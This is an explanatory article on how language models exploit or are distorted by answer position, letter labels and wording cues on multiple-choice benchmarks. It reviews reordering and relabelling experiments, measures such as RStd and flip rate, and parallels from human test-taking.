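# Test-taking shortcuts in language models on multiple-choice benchmarks

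## How multiple-choice benchmarks work and what can go wrong

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. Researchers give it the questions and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. The format is popular because each question has one right answer, so a computer can do the marking. Its weakness, which schools and examination boards encountered long before language models existed, is that a test-taker can get a question right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with its subject. These can include the position of the right answer in the list, the letter in front of it, and the wording of the options.

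### The parts of an item

*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used public ranking of models, gives an example from the benchmark MMLU. The question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through protein transporters called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase, and (D) through monocarboxylic acid transporters. A is correct.

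A question and its answers together are called an item. The question itself is the stem, and the four possible answers are the options. The option counted as correct is the key (the word also means the list of correct letters for a whole test), and the wrong options are distractors. Every option has content, a position in the list and a label. In this item, the GLUT4 answer is first and is labeled A. Letters nearly always run in order down the list, so position and label normally go together, and separating them takes a special experiment.

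### Three ways of reading an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. An evaluation program has to turn those probabilities into a choice among four options. Hugging Face compared three programs that do this differently for the same MMLU questions.

The code released with MMLU compares the probabilities a model gives to A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:" and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. It ignores all other words in the vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", but the model is still marked correct if the correct letter is more probable than the other three. This method is lenient towards weak models because it in effect limits their replies to valid answers.

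The January 2023 version of the evaluation program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compares the likelihoods of whole options. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in each option, including its letter, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. These logarithms are negative, so each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of tokens. Some set-ups score only the text of each option and leave the list of options out of the prompt, so the model cannot favour an option because of its position.

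The remaining method lets the model write and then searches the text for an answer. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, requires the model to generate the letter, so "Zygote" scores nothing. The center's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes this as a move away from the original MMLU method. Generated text is also more practical because companies that sell access to their models do not always expose the probabilities. But the program sometimes fails to find the model's choice in the text. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and several Claude models on 839 items from four Spanish health-profession examinations, and in one of their twelve set-ups they could not parse 11 of the answers.

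Evaluators usually place five solved examples before each MMLU question to show the model the expected format. Even with these examples, the same model can get quite different scores under the three methods.

### Chance level

With k options, a test-taker who picks blindly is right 1/k of the time on average: 25% with four options, 10% with ten. An accuracy of 30% is therefore close to nothing on one test and a real achievement on another. Chance-normalised accuracy puts both on one scale, on which blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

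(kA − 1) / (k − 1)

where A is the raw accuracy. The formula follows from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose it can answer a share p of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Then A = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the expression above. A model with 70% on a four-option test has a normalised accuracy of (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 0.60. The same 70% on a ten-option test comes to 0.67.

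Examination boards have built the same correction into their marking. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) report a rule of one point for a correct answer and minus a quarter for an error on the SAT, the American college admission test. If a candidate leaves nothing blank, the average score per five-option question is A − (1 − A)/4, which equals (5A − 1)/4. The Spanish medical examination in the study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues gives three points for a correct answer and deducts one for an error. With four options and no blanks, the average score per question is three times the normalised accuracy.

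Normalising scores for chance assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly, but a simple rule can do better than blind guessing. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tried choosing the longest option on 839 Spanish medical questions and got 34.6% right. After normalisation, the rule still scores about 0.13, even though it uses no medical knowledge.

### The benchmarks that recur

Most studies of shortcuts use the same few tests. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of twelve benchmarks, records the subject and origin of several of these tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of the newer tests were developed from older ones.

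| Benchmark | Subject | Origin of the items | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | 57 fields, from humanities to science | Examinations for students | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU | Largely MMLU items, with extra distractors from GPT-4 Turbo | up to 10 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science; the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Examinations for students | 4 in nearly all items |
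| HellaSwag | Common sense: choosing the likeliest continuation of a short text | Distractors from a language model | 4 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | The benchmark's own authors | 4 in one common version, 2 in a later one |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science; a selected part of GPQA | Specialists in each field | 4 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions across many fields | Experts working with language models | about 10 |

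Examination boards, paid annotators and language models write different kinds of distractors, and so leave different kinds of clues.

### Construct validity and two kinds of problem

In testing, a construct is the skill that a test claims to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that skill. García-Hidalgo and colleagues draw on the psychometrician Samuel Messick to describe two ways a test can fall short. It may capture too little of the skill, or things other than the skill may affect the score. They add that evidence from human test-takers does not automatically apply to a model, which may have seen the exam material before and may reach its answers differently.

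Multiple-choice benchmarks can fail in both ways. Chandak and colleagues describe an open question as having a set of acceptable answers, any of which the model may produce. A multiple-choice item lists one of those answers among wrong ones, and the model has to pick it out. Telling a correct answer from three wrong ones is a narrower task than producing it. If a benchmark is meant to show that a model can answer medical questions, the multiple-choice format therefore measures only part of that construct, even when every item is flawless.

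Selection bias in the model and clues in the test can also affect the score, and they are easy to confuse because both look like guessing. Selection bias is a preference for some options regardless of their content. It includes position bias, a preference for a certain place in the list, and label bias, a preference for a certain letter. Clues are features of the options' wording that may give away the correct answer. A shortcut is any way of picking the correct answer that does not require the skill the item was written to test.

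Balepur and colleagues give an example of a wording cue. The stem asks which item belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The soda can is the only drink on the list. A test-taker who simply looks for the odd one out will choose it, and be right, without reading the stem. (A capable model might also work out from the four options what the question must have been, which is a less worrying route to the same answer.)

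A model's preference for one option letter affects its score differently depending on whether the preference only settles guesses or also overrides answers the model could have worked out. Suppose a model can properly answer 60% of a four-option test. If it guesses blindly on the rest, it scores 70%. If it instead chooses A whenever it cannot answer, it still scores 70% as long as the keys are spread evenly over the letters, because A is right on a quarter of those items. Bar-Hillel and Attali make the same point about human guessers. Against a randomised key with k options, a guess based on position succeeds with probability exactly 1/k, whichever position it favours. A preference strong enough to override what the model could have worked out is more harmful. A preference for A can correct an answer only where A is the key, and on the other three quarters of the items it can only introduce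 an error or make no difference. So with an even key, selection bias mostly adds error, and it makes individual answers depend on the order of the options.

Shuffling the options does not remove a wording cue such as length. The longest option is still the longest, and across the whole test it is correct more often than chance would predict. If the invented model fell back on length instead of the letter A, and length worked as well for it as on the Spanish examinations, it would score about 74%. That score alone would not distinguish it from a model with more knowledge. However, the presence of a cue in a test does not prove that a model relies on it, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear link between surface cues and correct answers in the models they tested.

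This division fails when the correct answers are not spread evenly across the options. If A were correct on 40% of the unknown items, the habit of choosing A would raise the score to 76%, turning a quirk of the model into a successful shortcut. Examination boards have long known about this danger.

### The same problems in human testing

Educational researchers call the human version of these skills test-wiseness. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use the features and format of a test, or the situation of taking it, to get a high score (quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*). *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two forms of a 24-item test built around six cues, including the length of the correct option and words that the stem shares with an option. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged about 65%. The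 group was small, but scores on the two forms were moderately correlated (0.68), so they reflected something more stable than luck.

Most cues get into a test by accident. Writers make the correct option long because they want it to be indisputable, according to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*. Grammatical errors tend to fall on the distractors because the writer pays more attention to the right answer, as *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains. Its example is a question about the easiest way to keep up with medical information. Four of the five options are plural nouns, so only the correct answer, "The internet", fits the singular stem.

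Test writers have rules for keeping such clues out. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) checks 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Several bear directly on shortcuts. Haladyna and colleagues advise writers to vary the position of the right answer, keep the options about equal in length, make every distractor plausible, avoid words such as "always" and "never", avoid options that echo the stem, and use "none of the above" with care.

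*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* found that flaws in test questions helped students modestly. The mean score was 0.66 on items where the longest choice was correct and 0.62 on items without that flaw, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The gap was larger for items with clues in the form of eponymous terms, at 0.71 against 0.63.

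*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001; journal version 2003) found that people who write a single multiple-choice question tend to put the right answer in the middle of the list, and that people who answer one tend to look for it there. Both groups preferred middle positions to extreme ones by up to three or four to one. The preference is much weaker in real tests. About 55% of wrong answers on a typical four-option test fall in the two central positions, compared with 50% if they were spread evenly. The measure uses only wrong answers because the position of right answers depends on where the test-maker put them. Even this slight preference made questions with the correct option in the middle easier and less effective at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The wider evidence on people is less settled. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice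 Items*, which reports two experiments with a national test, calls earlier research on option position inconclusive.

Test-makers responded by balancing the answer key so that the correct answer appears in each position about equally often. At Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, the unwritten rules for a section of 25 four-option questions let the correct answer appear in each position four to nine times, but never in the same position more than three times in a row. Bar-Hillel and Attali found traces of a similar policy in ten published SATs, which had no runs of more than three identical positions, although about seven would be expected by chance.

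They then showed that a candidate can exploit this by answering every question she can, counting how often each answer position has come up, and choosing the rarest one for all the remaining questions. In a simulation, this raised the chance of a correct guess from roughly 20% to between 22% and 33%, with larger gains for candidates who already knew more. On the verbal part of the SAT, the strategy added 10 to 16 points. Randomising the key removes the advantage, and the Israeli institute began doing so in 1999 as a result of this work.

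The counting trick matters little for language models, because evaluation programs normally send each question in a separate prompt, so the model has no earlier answers to count. Models can still use clues within a question, as students can, and benchmark builders have been less careful about these clues than examination boards. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

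## Reordering experiments: moving the right answer

A model that knows the answer to a question should choose that answer wherever it appears in the list. Researchers can check this by repeating the question with the options in a different order each time. The wording stays the same, so a change in the model's choice must come from the new order or from randomness in the model's output. Researchers can measure the effect in several ways, and a model can appear unaffected on one measure but badly affected on another.

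### How researchers reorder the options

The simplest method puts the right answer in the same position for every question. Researchers run the whole benchmark with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on, and compare the scores. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) used questions from Chilean teacher examinations and swapped the right answer with whichever option was in the target position, leaving the other two in place.

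Cyclic rotation moves every option one place at a time. A question with its options in the order 1234 is repeated as 2341, 3412 and 4123, so each option appears once in each position. Rotation uses only four of the 24 possible orders, which requires fewer model runs but leaves most orders untested. For example, option 2 comes directly after option 1 in three of the four rotations.

In a harsher method, researchers use the answer key to look, on each question, for one order of the answer options that the model gets wrong and another that it gets right. The lowest possible score counts only the questions the model gets right in every order, and the highest counts every question it gets right in at least one.

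Researchers can also keep the key in place and move only the distractors. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) describes a test that keeps the right answer at D in every question and swaps the first two options. Models still changed their answers, GPT-3.5-turbo more than GPT-4. This slightly complicates the fixed-key method, because moving the key always moves at least one distractor too.

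None of these designs can tell a preference for the letter A from a preference for first place.

### Position gap, RStd and flip rate

Suppose each question has k options, and let rᵢ be the model's accuracy when the correct answer is in position i. The position gap is the highest of these k accuracies minus the lowest.

The recall standard deviation, or RStd, uses all of them:

RStd = √( [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²] / k )

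where m is the average of the k accuracies. Recall is a statistician's word for the share of questions with key A on which the model answers A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced this measure as an alternative to counting how often a model picks each letter, since such a count depends on how often each letter is correct. With four options, the position gap always lies between 2 and 2.83 times RStd, so a reader can roughly convert one into the other.

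Flip rate is the share of questions on which a model chooses an option with different content when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, count a question as flipped unless the model picks the same content in every rotation. Testing more orders gives a model more chances to change its answer, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of orders are not comparable.

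Position gap and RStd compare averages over the whole test, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. In a flip rate nothing cancels.

### A worked example

Three versions of the invented model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test can show how the measures differ. All three get that 60% right in any order. On the other 40%, the first always picks A, the second makes a new random guess each time, and the third picks the longest option, which is right as often as it was on the Spanish medical questions.

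| | Picks A | Guesses at random | Picks the longest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a balanced key | 70% | 70% | about 74% |
| Score with the key always at A | 100% | about 70% | about 74% |
| Score with the key always at D | 60% | about 70% | about 74% |
| Position gap | 40 points | near 0 | 0 |
| RStd | 17.3 points | near 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate over four rotations | 40% | 39.4% | 0% |

The model that picks A has accuracies of 100%, 60%, 60% and 60% across the four positions, which average 70%. The deviations from that average are 30, −10, −10 and −10 points. Their squares average 300, so the standard deviation is 17.3 points. Each rotation brings a different option to position A, so the model's choice changes on every question it does not know, and its flip rate is 40%.

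The random guesser picks the same content four times in a row with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 64. It therefore flips on 63/64 of the unknown questions, or 39.4% of the whole test. Its flip rate is almost identical to the strongly biased model's, although it has no bias. RStd separates the two easily, but a model with an RStd near 0 can still give unstable answers.

Reordering has no effect on the model that picks the longest option. This model has the most inflated score of the three, and it passes every test in the table. Reordering experiments can detect selection bias and instability, but not reliance on clues in the wording.

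With an unbalanced answer key, the score of the model that picks A changes to 76% if A is correct for 40% of the questions and to 64% if A is correct for only 10%. Its RStd is 17.3 in both cases, because RStd compares the accuracy for each answer position, regardless of how many questions have their correct answer there.

A search for the worst order would give the biased model a range from 60% to 100%. The random guesser would get nearly the same range, because over 24 orders it will almost certainly get each unknown question right at least once and wrong at least once. The range therefore measures how many questions a model is unsure of, whether or not it is biased.

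### The 2023 experiments

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the worst-order search on GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT with five sets of questions: one on common sense, one on logical deduction, and the MMLU subjects abstract algebra, high school chemistry and professional law. GPT-4's scores varied least in logical deduction, from 84.2% to 97.3%, and most in abstract algebra, where it scored 57% in the ordinary order but 27% to 80% with orders chosen to hurt or help it. InstructGPT's scores varied more, from 24.6% to 98.7% in logical deduction. Solved examples in the prompt helped only a little.

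Much of this range could simply reflect uncertainty, as with the random guesser. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three options and their position then affects which one it picks. The range did tend to be wider where a model made more errors. One question that both models had trouble with asked what most items in shops are, even during a sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could plausibly be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. The paper does not give the rate for questions with stable answers, which would make that figure more informative.

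There is better evidence that position itself has some effect. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had the models rank the options, then moved only the top two. This alone reproduced between 20% and 72% of the original range. With five options, GPT-4 favored its first choice most when that option was at A and its second choice was at E, while InstructGPT did so when the positions were reversed. Placing the two options next to each other weakened the effect. A model that guessed blindly would not respond to the arrangement this way.

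Zheng and colleagues used the fixed-key method, under which random guessing produces no position gap. They tested twenty models and, for six of them, report MMLU accuracy with every right answer moved to the same letter. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original order | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
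| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

The position preferences are often large, but they differ from model to model. llama-30B does best when the correct answer is at A, and gpt-3.5-turbo when it is at C. falcon-40B also does best at C, but its instruction-tuned version does best at D. Zheng and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to have similar preferences, but they did not. Each model's own preferences were moderately similar across subjects. Human test-takers, by contrast, share a preference for the middle of the list.

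The original scores are close to the average of the four moved scores. For llama-30B the average is 53.4% and the original score is 53.1%, and for gpt-3.5-turbo both are 67.2%. This is expected from the worked example when correct answers are spread roughly evenly across the four positions. Lelièvre and colleagues found the same on 899 of their teaching questions. Some of their models did noticeably worse when the correct answer was at D, but their ordinary scores stayed close to the four-position average. A strong position bias can therefore have little effect on the total score if the correct answers are evenly spread, but if they were all at A, llama-30B would score higher than gpt-3.5-turbo.

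### Do larger models have less position bias?

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the fixed-key test on eight newer models. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family and range from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other three are DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 MMLU questions in English and 1,425 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

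In English they tried four prompts. The model either answered directly or was told to think step by step (a simple way to get a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), and it saw either no solved examples or five. In the other languages they used only the step-by-step prompt without examples. The table gives the position gaps in points, with each model's worst non-English result in the last column.

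| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
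| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Some of the smallest gaps may be due to chance. A gap cannot be negative, so even an unbiased model will usually have a small one. The random guesser from the worked example would have an average gap of about half a point on the English questions and about 1.5 points on the smaller sets in other languages.

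Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger greatly reduces position bias, but their results support this only at the bottom of the size range. Qwen3-1.7B is clearly the worst, with an average gap of 20.7 points over the four English prompts, against 5.4 for Qwen3-8B. Above 8B, the gap does not shrink steadily. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average of all eight models, at 3.8, but Qwen3-235B averages 6.6. When the models answer directly without examples, Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, also has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B on this prompt.

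The results in other languages are more erratic. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 4.1 in Spanish. Its average gap over the four languages is 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-32B has a gap of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues do not explain these outliers, so it is unclear whether the models chose different answers or only wrote them in a form that the marking program did not recognise. Only DeepSeek-V4 has small gaps in every language.

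Solved examples can also create a bias. When given five examples and asked to answer directly, Qwen3-1.7B loses 56.9 points when the correct answer moves from A to B. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rises from 1.6 points without examples to 10.1 with them. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, and five examples can never cover four letters evenly. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in llama-30B, which chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them.

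There is better evidence that reasoning narrows the gap than that model size does. Without examples in the prompt, telling models to think step by step narrows the English gap for six of the eight, and DeepSeek-V4's gap falls from 8.1 points to 1.5. With five examples, the instruction narrows the gap for every model except GPT-5.2, whose gap widens from 2.2 points to 8.1.

Li and colleagues go further and call thinking models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, nearly immune to position bias. They tested this on multiple-choice questions by turning on thinking mode in two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2's performance became more even across answer positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already so even that it had little room to improve, and its accuracy was slightly lower with thinking on. The multiple-choice evidence for near immunity is therefore one model's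 clear improvement.

### Even scores, unstable answers

Li and colleagues measured the position gap but not the flip rate. Hanna and Feng measured both flip rate and RStd, on four smaller models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, twenty from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge. Each model answered every rotation of each question, once with only a letter and once after a brief explanation of its reasoning. The MMLU results were:

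| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, reasoning | RStd, direct | RStd, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% | 20.3% | 13.1% | 2.02 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 2.29 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 5.56 | 0.81 |

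Flip rates for direct answers run from 20% to 55%, which is high for models with such low RStd values. Claude Haiku 4.5 has almost no position bias on average, but it changes its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. Its flips mostly cancel out, like the random guesser's. Flip rates are lower on the easier ARC-Challenge questions, from 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30% for Llama.

The flip rate also limits how much of a score can come from stable answers. Llama chose the same option in all four rotations on only 45% of the MMLU questions, but it scored 59% in the original order. So at least 14 points of that score came from questions on which it chose a different option in at least one other rotation.

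With reasoning, Llama's RStd dropped from 5.56 to 0.81. By the conversion above, its position gap shrank from between 11 and 16 points to about 2. But its flip rate barely moved, and it still changed its answer on 53% of the questions. A study that measured only the position gap would make Llama look almost unaffected by option order.

Hanna and Feng also asked Llama 100 of the MMLU questions four times each without changing the order. Llama gave the same answer all four times on 90 questions when it answered directly, but on only 73 when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore made its answers more random, even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. Some of the flips after reasoning would have happened without any reordering. Reasoning probably weakened Llama's bias towards particular positions but added random variation, so the flip rate stayed about the same.

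Qwen2.5-7B was also less consistent when it reasoned, giving identical answers on 79 of the 100 repeated questions, compared with 99 without reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 100 to 96. Comparing a flip rate with a repeat rate like this one gives some idea of how many flips the order causes.

### Does chain of thought help?

The studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Zheng and colleagues concluded that chain of thought does little to reduce selection bias. It lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU but left it almost unchanged on ARC-Challenge, where it went from 3.3 to 3.4. Simply asking the model to consider the options without bias raised RStd on both benchmarks.

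Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked their models to write an explanation before answering. InstructGPT's accuracy fell on all five sets of questions, while GPT-4's rose on four of them. They concluded that the method is unreliable for multiple-choice questions. However, accuracy with the options in one order cannot show whether a model has become more or less sensitive to the order of the options.

Li and colleagues found smaller position gaps with step-by-step prompts for most of their models. In Hanna and Feng's results, reasoning clearly lowered the flip rate on both benchmarks for only one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped more often on ARC-Challenge with reasoning (11.0% of the time) than without it (8.4%). For Qwen2.5-7B, RStd rose on both benchmarks even though accuracy also rose slightly.

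Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the models. Reasoning barely changed gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU, which went from 67.2% to 66.8%. If reasoning doesn't help a model resolve the questions it is unsure about, option position can affect those answers as much as before. GPT-4.1 mini gained more than seven points, and its answers also became more stable under reordering. But accuracy gains don't explain the result for Llama, which improved by more than six points while its answers flipped as often as before.

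Chain of thought usually makes recent models' accuracy more uniform across answer positions, but there is much less evidence that it keeps individual answers stable when the options are reordered. Uniform accuracy is enough for a researcher who wants an average score on a balanced test, but the flip rate matters more to someone who relies on a model's answer to a single question.

### When "all of the above" looks like position bias

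RStd can also be high for reasons unrelated to the model. Zheng and colleagues computed it with the answer options in their original order, so it compares questions whose key is A with different questions whose key is B, C or D. If the questions with key D are harder, a model will do worse on them, and RStd will rise even if the model has no bias against D.

Hanna and Feng found a clear case of this. Options such as "all of the above" and "none of the above" refer to the rest of the list, so test-writers usually put them last. Such an option was the right answer to 41 questions in the MMLU sample, and it was at D in 37 of them. Hanna and Feng had the models rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, so position could not affect the ratings, and took the highest-rated option as the answer. GPT-4.1 mini still got only 77.4% right when the right answer had originally been at D,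 compared with 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. Its RStd was 3.20, compared with 2.02 when it saw the full list in rotation.

This is because a model cannot evaluate "all of the above" without the options before it. When Hanna and Feng removed the questions whose correct answer was "all of the above", accuracy with the correct answer at D rose to 82.6%, and most of the apparent bias disappeared.

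Computing RStd over all rotations solves this problem because every question appears once with its key in each position, so the comparison uses identical sets of questions. But rotation, like the fixed-key method, damages the same questions in another way. It can put "all of the above" first, with no options above it to refer to. The 41 questions make up 3.6% of the sample, so in the worst case they could account for 3.6 points of a position gap, which is about the entire gap for several models tested by Li and colleagues. Models may well understand the misplaced option, in which case the effect is much smaller. Leaving such questions out of reordering experiments would eliminate it.

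### Voting over rotations

One remedy is to ask each question in every rotation and take the option with the most votes. Each option then appears in every position, so a preference for one position cannot favour any option. In the worked example, the model that picks A would give each option one vote on every question it does not know. With ties broken at random, it would get a quarter of those questions right and still score 70%. Voting can raise accuracy only when a model picks the right answer in enough rotations for it to win the vote.

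Hanna and Feng found modest gains from voting. For direct answers on MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, about 1 point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, and 2.8 points for Llama. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, only Llama's gain of 3.4 points was significant. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who took a majority vote over ten random orders, report gains of 0 to 2 points for GPT-4 and 1 to 8 points for InstructGPT.

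Voting helped more when the models reasoned first. Llama's MMLU accuracy rose from 65.6% with reasoning alone to 70.7% with reasoning and a vote, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 86.8% to 90.3%. But the models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so some of the gain may come from having four attempts. A vote over four runs with the options in the same order would show how much, but Hanna and Feng did not include one. Voting also takes four requests per question instead of one.

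Hanna and Feng also tried hiding the options until the model had written a free answer, then asking it to choose the closest option. This method reduced GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU from 20.3% to 12.6% and left its accuracy about the same. The improvement is partly a result of the procedure, because the researchers used the same free answer for all four rotations and repeated only the matching. On ARC-Challenge, the method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 89.4% to 84.0% and raised its flip rate from 14.2% to 20.0%.

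In a final variation, a program matched the free answer to an option by comparing the texts. The order of the options didn't affect the match, so the flip rate was zero for every model. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell to 46.7%, probably because its free answers often used different words from the options.

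## Relabelling experiments: letter or place

When researchers move the right answer from the top of a list to third place, its letter also changes from A to C. If accuracy then drops, the model may be biased towards the letter A, the top of the list, or both, and reordering alone can't show which. The cause matters because new labels might fix a bias towards a letter but wouldn't fix a bias towards the first position.

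### How to separate the two

Researchers have tried three ways of separating an option's letter from its place in the list. One is to leave the texts in place and shuffle the letters, so that the list runs B, D, A, C. Another is to remove the letters and have the model give the text of its answer. The third is to replace the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, and then shuffle the symbols.

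After shuffling, the result depends on how researchers group the questions. Take the invented model that can answer 60% of a four-option test and picks A on the rest, and compare it with a twin that picks the first option on the rest. With shuffled letters, their position gaps would be:

| | Questions grouped by the letter of the right answer | Questions grouped by its place |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the letter A | 40 points | 0 |
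| Picks the first option | 0 | 40 points |

The model that picks A has the same gap as before when results are grouped by letter, but the gap disappears when they are grouped by place, because A is equally likely to appear anywhere in the list. The twin shows the opposite pattern. A shuffled test can therefore identify the cause if researchers know which grouping they used.

### The case against the letters

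Zheng and colleagues concluded that selection bias comes mainly from the letters. They propose that a model gives some letters a higher starting probability than others, whatever the options contain. Their main comparison used gpt-3.5-turbo without solved examples and measured bias with RStd, the spread of accuracy across letters.

| Labels | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
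|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed RStd. Zheng and colleagues group questions by letter, so if the models had only preferred certain places, shuffling would have averaged out that preference and brought RStd close to zero. Removing the letters did bring it close to zero. Both results suggest that the models prefer certain letters.

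The MMLU figures are more reliable than those for ARC-Challenge, which has fewer than 300 questions per letter. With so few questions, chance alone would give an unbiased model an RStd of about 1.7, so most of the differences in the ARC-Challenge column are too small to interpret. On MMLU, even putting brackets around the letters raised RStd from 5.5 to 8.1, although neither the letters nor their places had changed.

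Other models fit the explanation less well. Without letters, llama-13B and vicuna-v1.3-7B showed only marginal bias, but llama-30B, vicuna-v1.3-33B and falcon-40B still showed pronounced bias. Removing the letters slightly increased bias on MMLU and ARC-Challenge for llama-2-13B and llama-2-70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and place preferences may have partly cancelled each other out in these models. They describe position bias as real but irregular across models and tasks.

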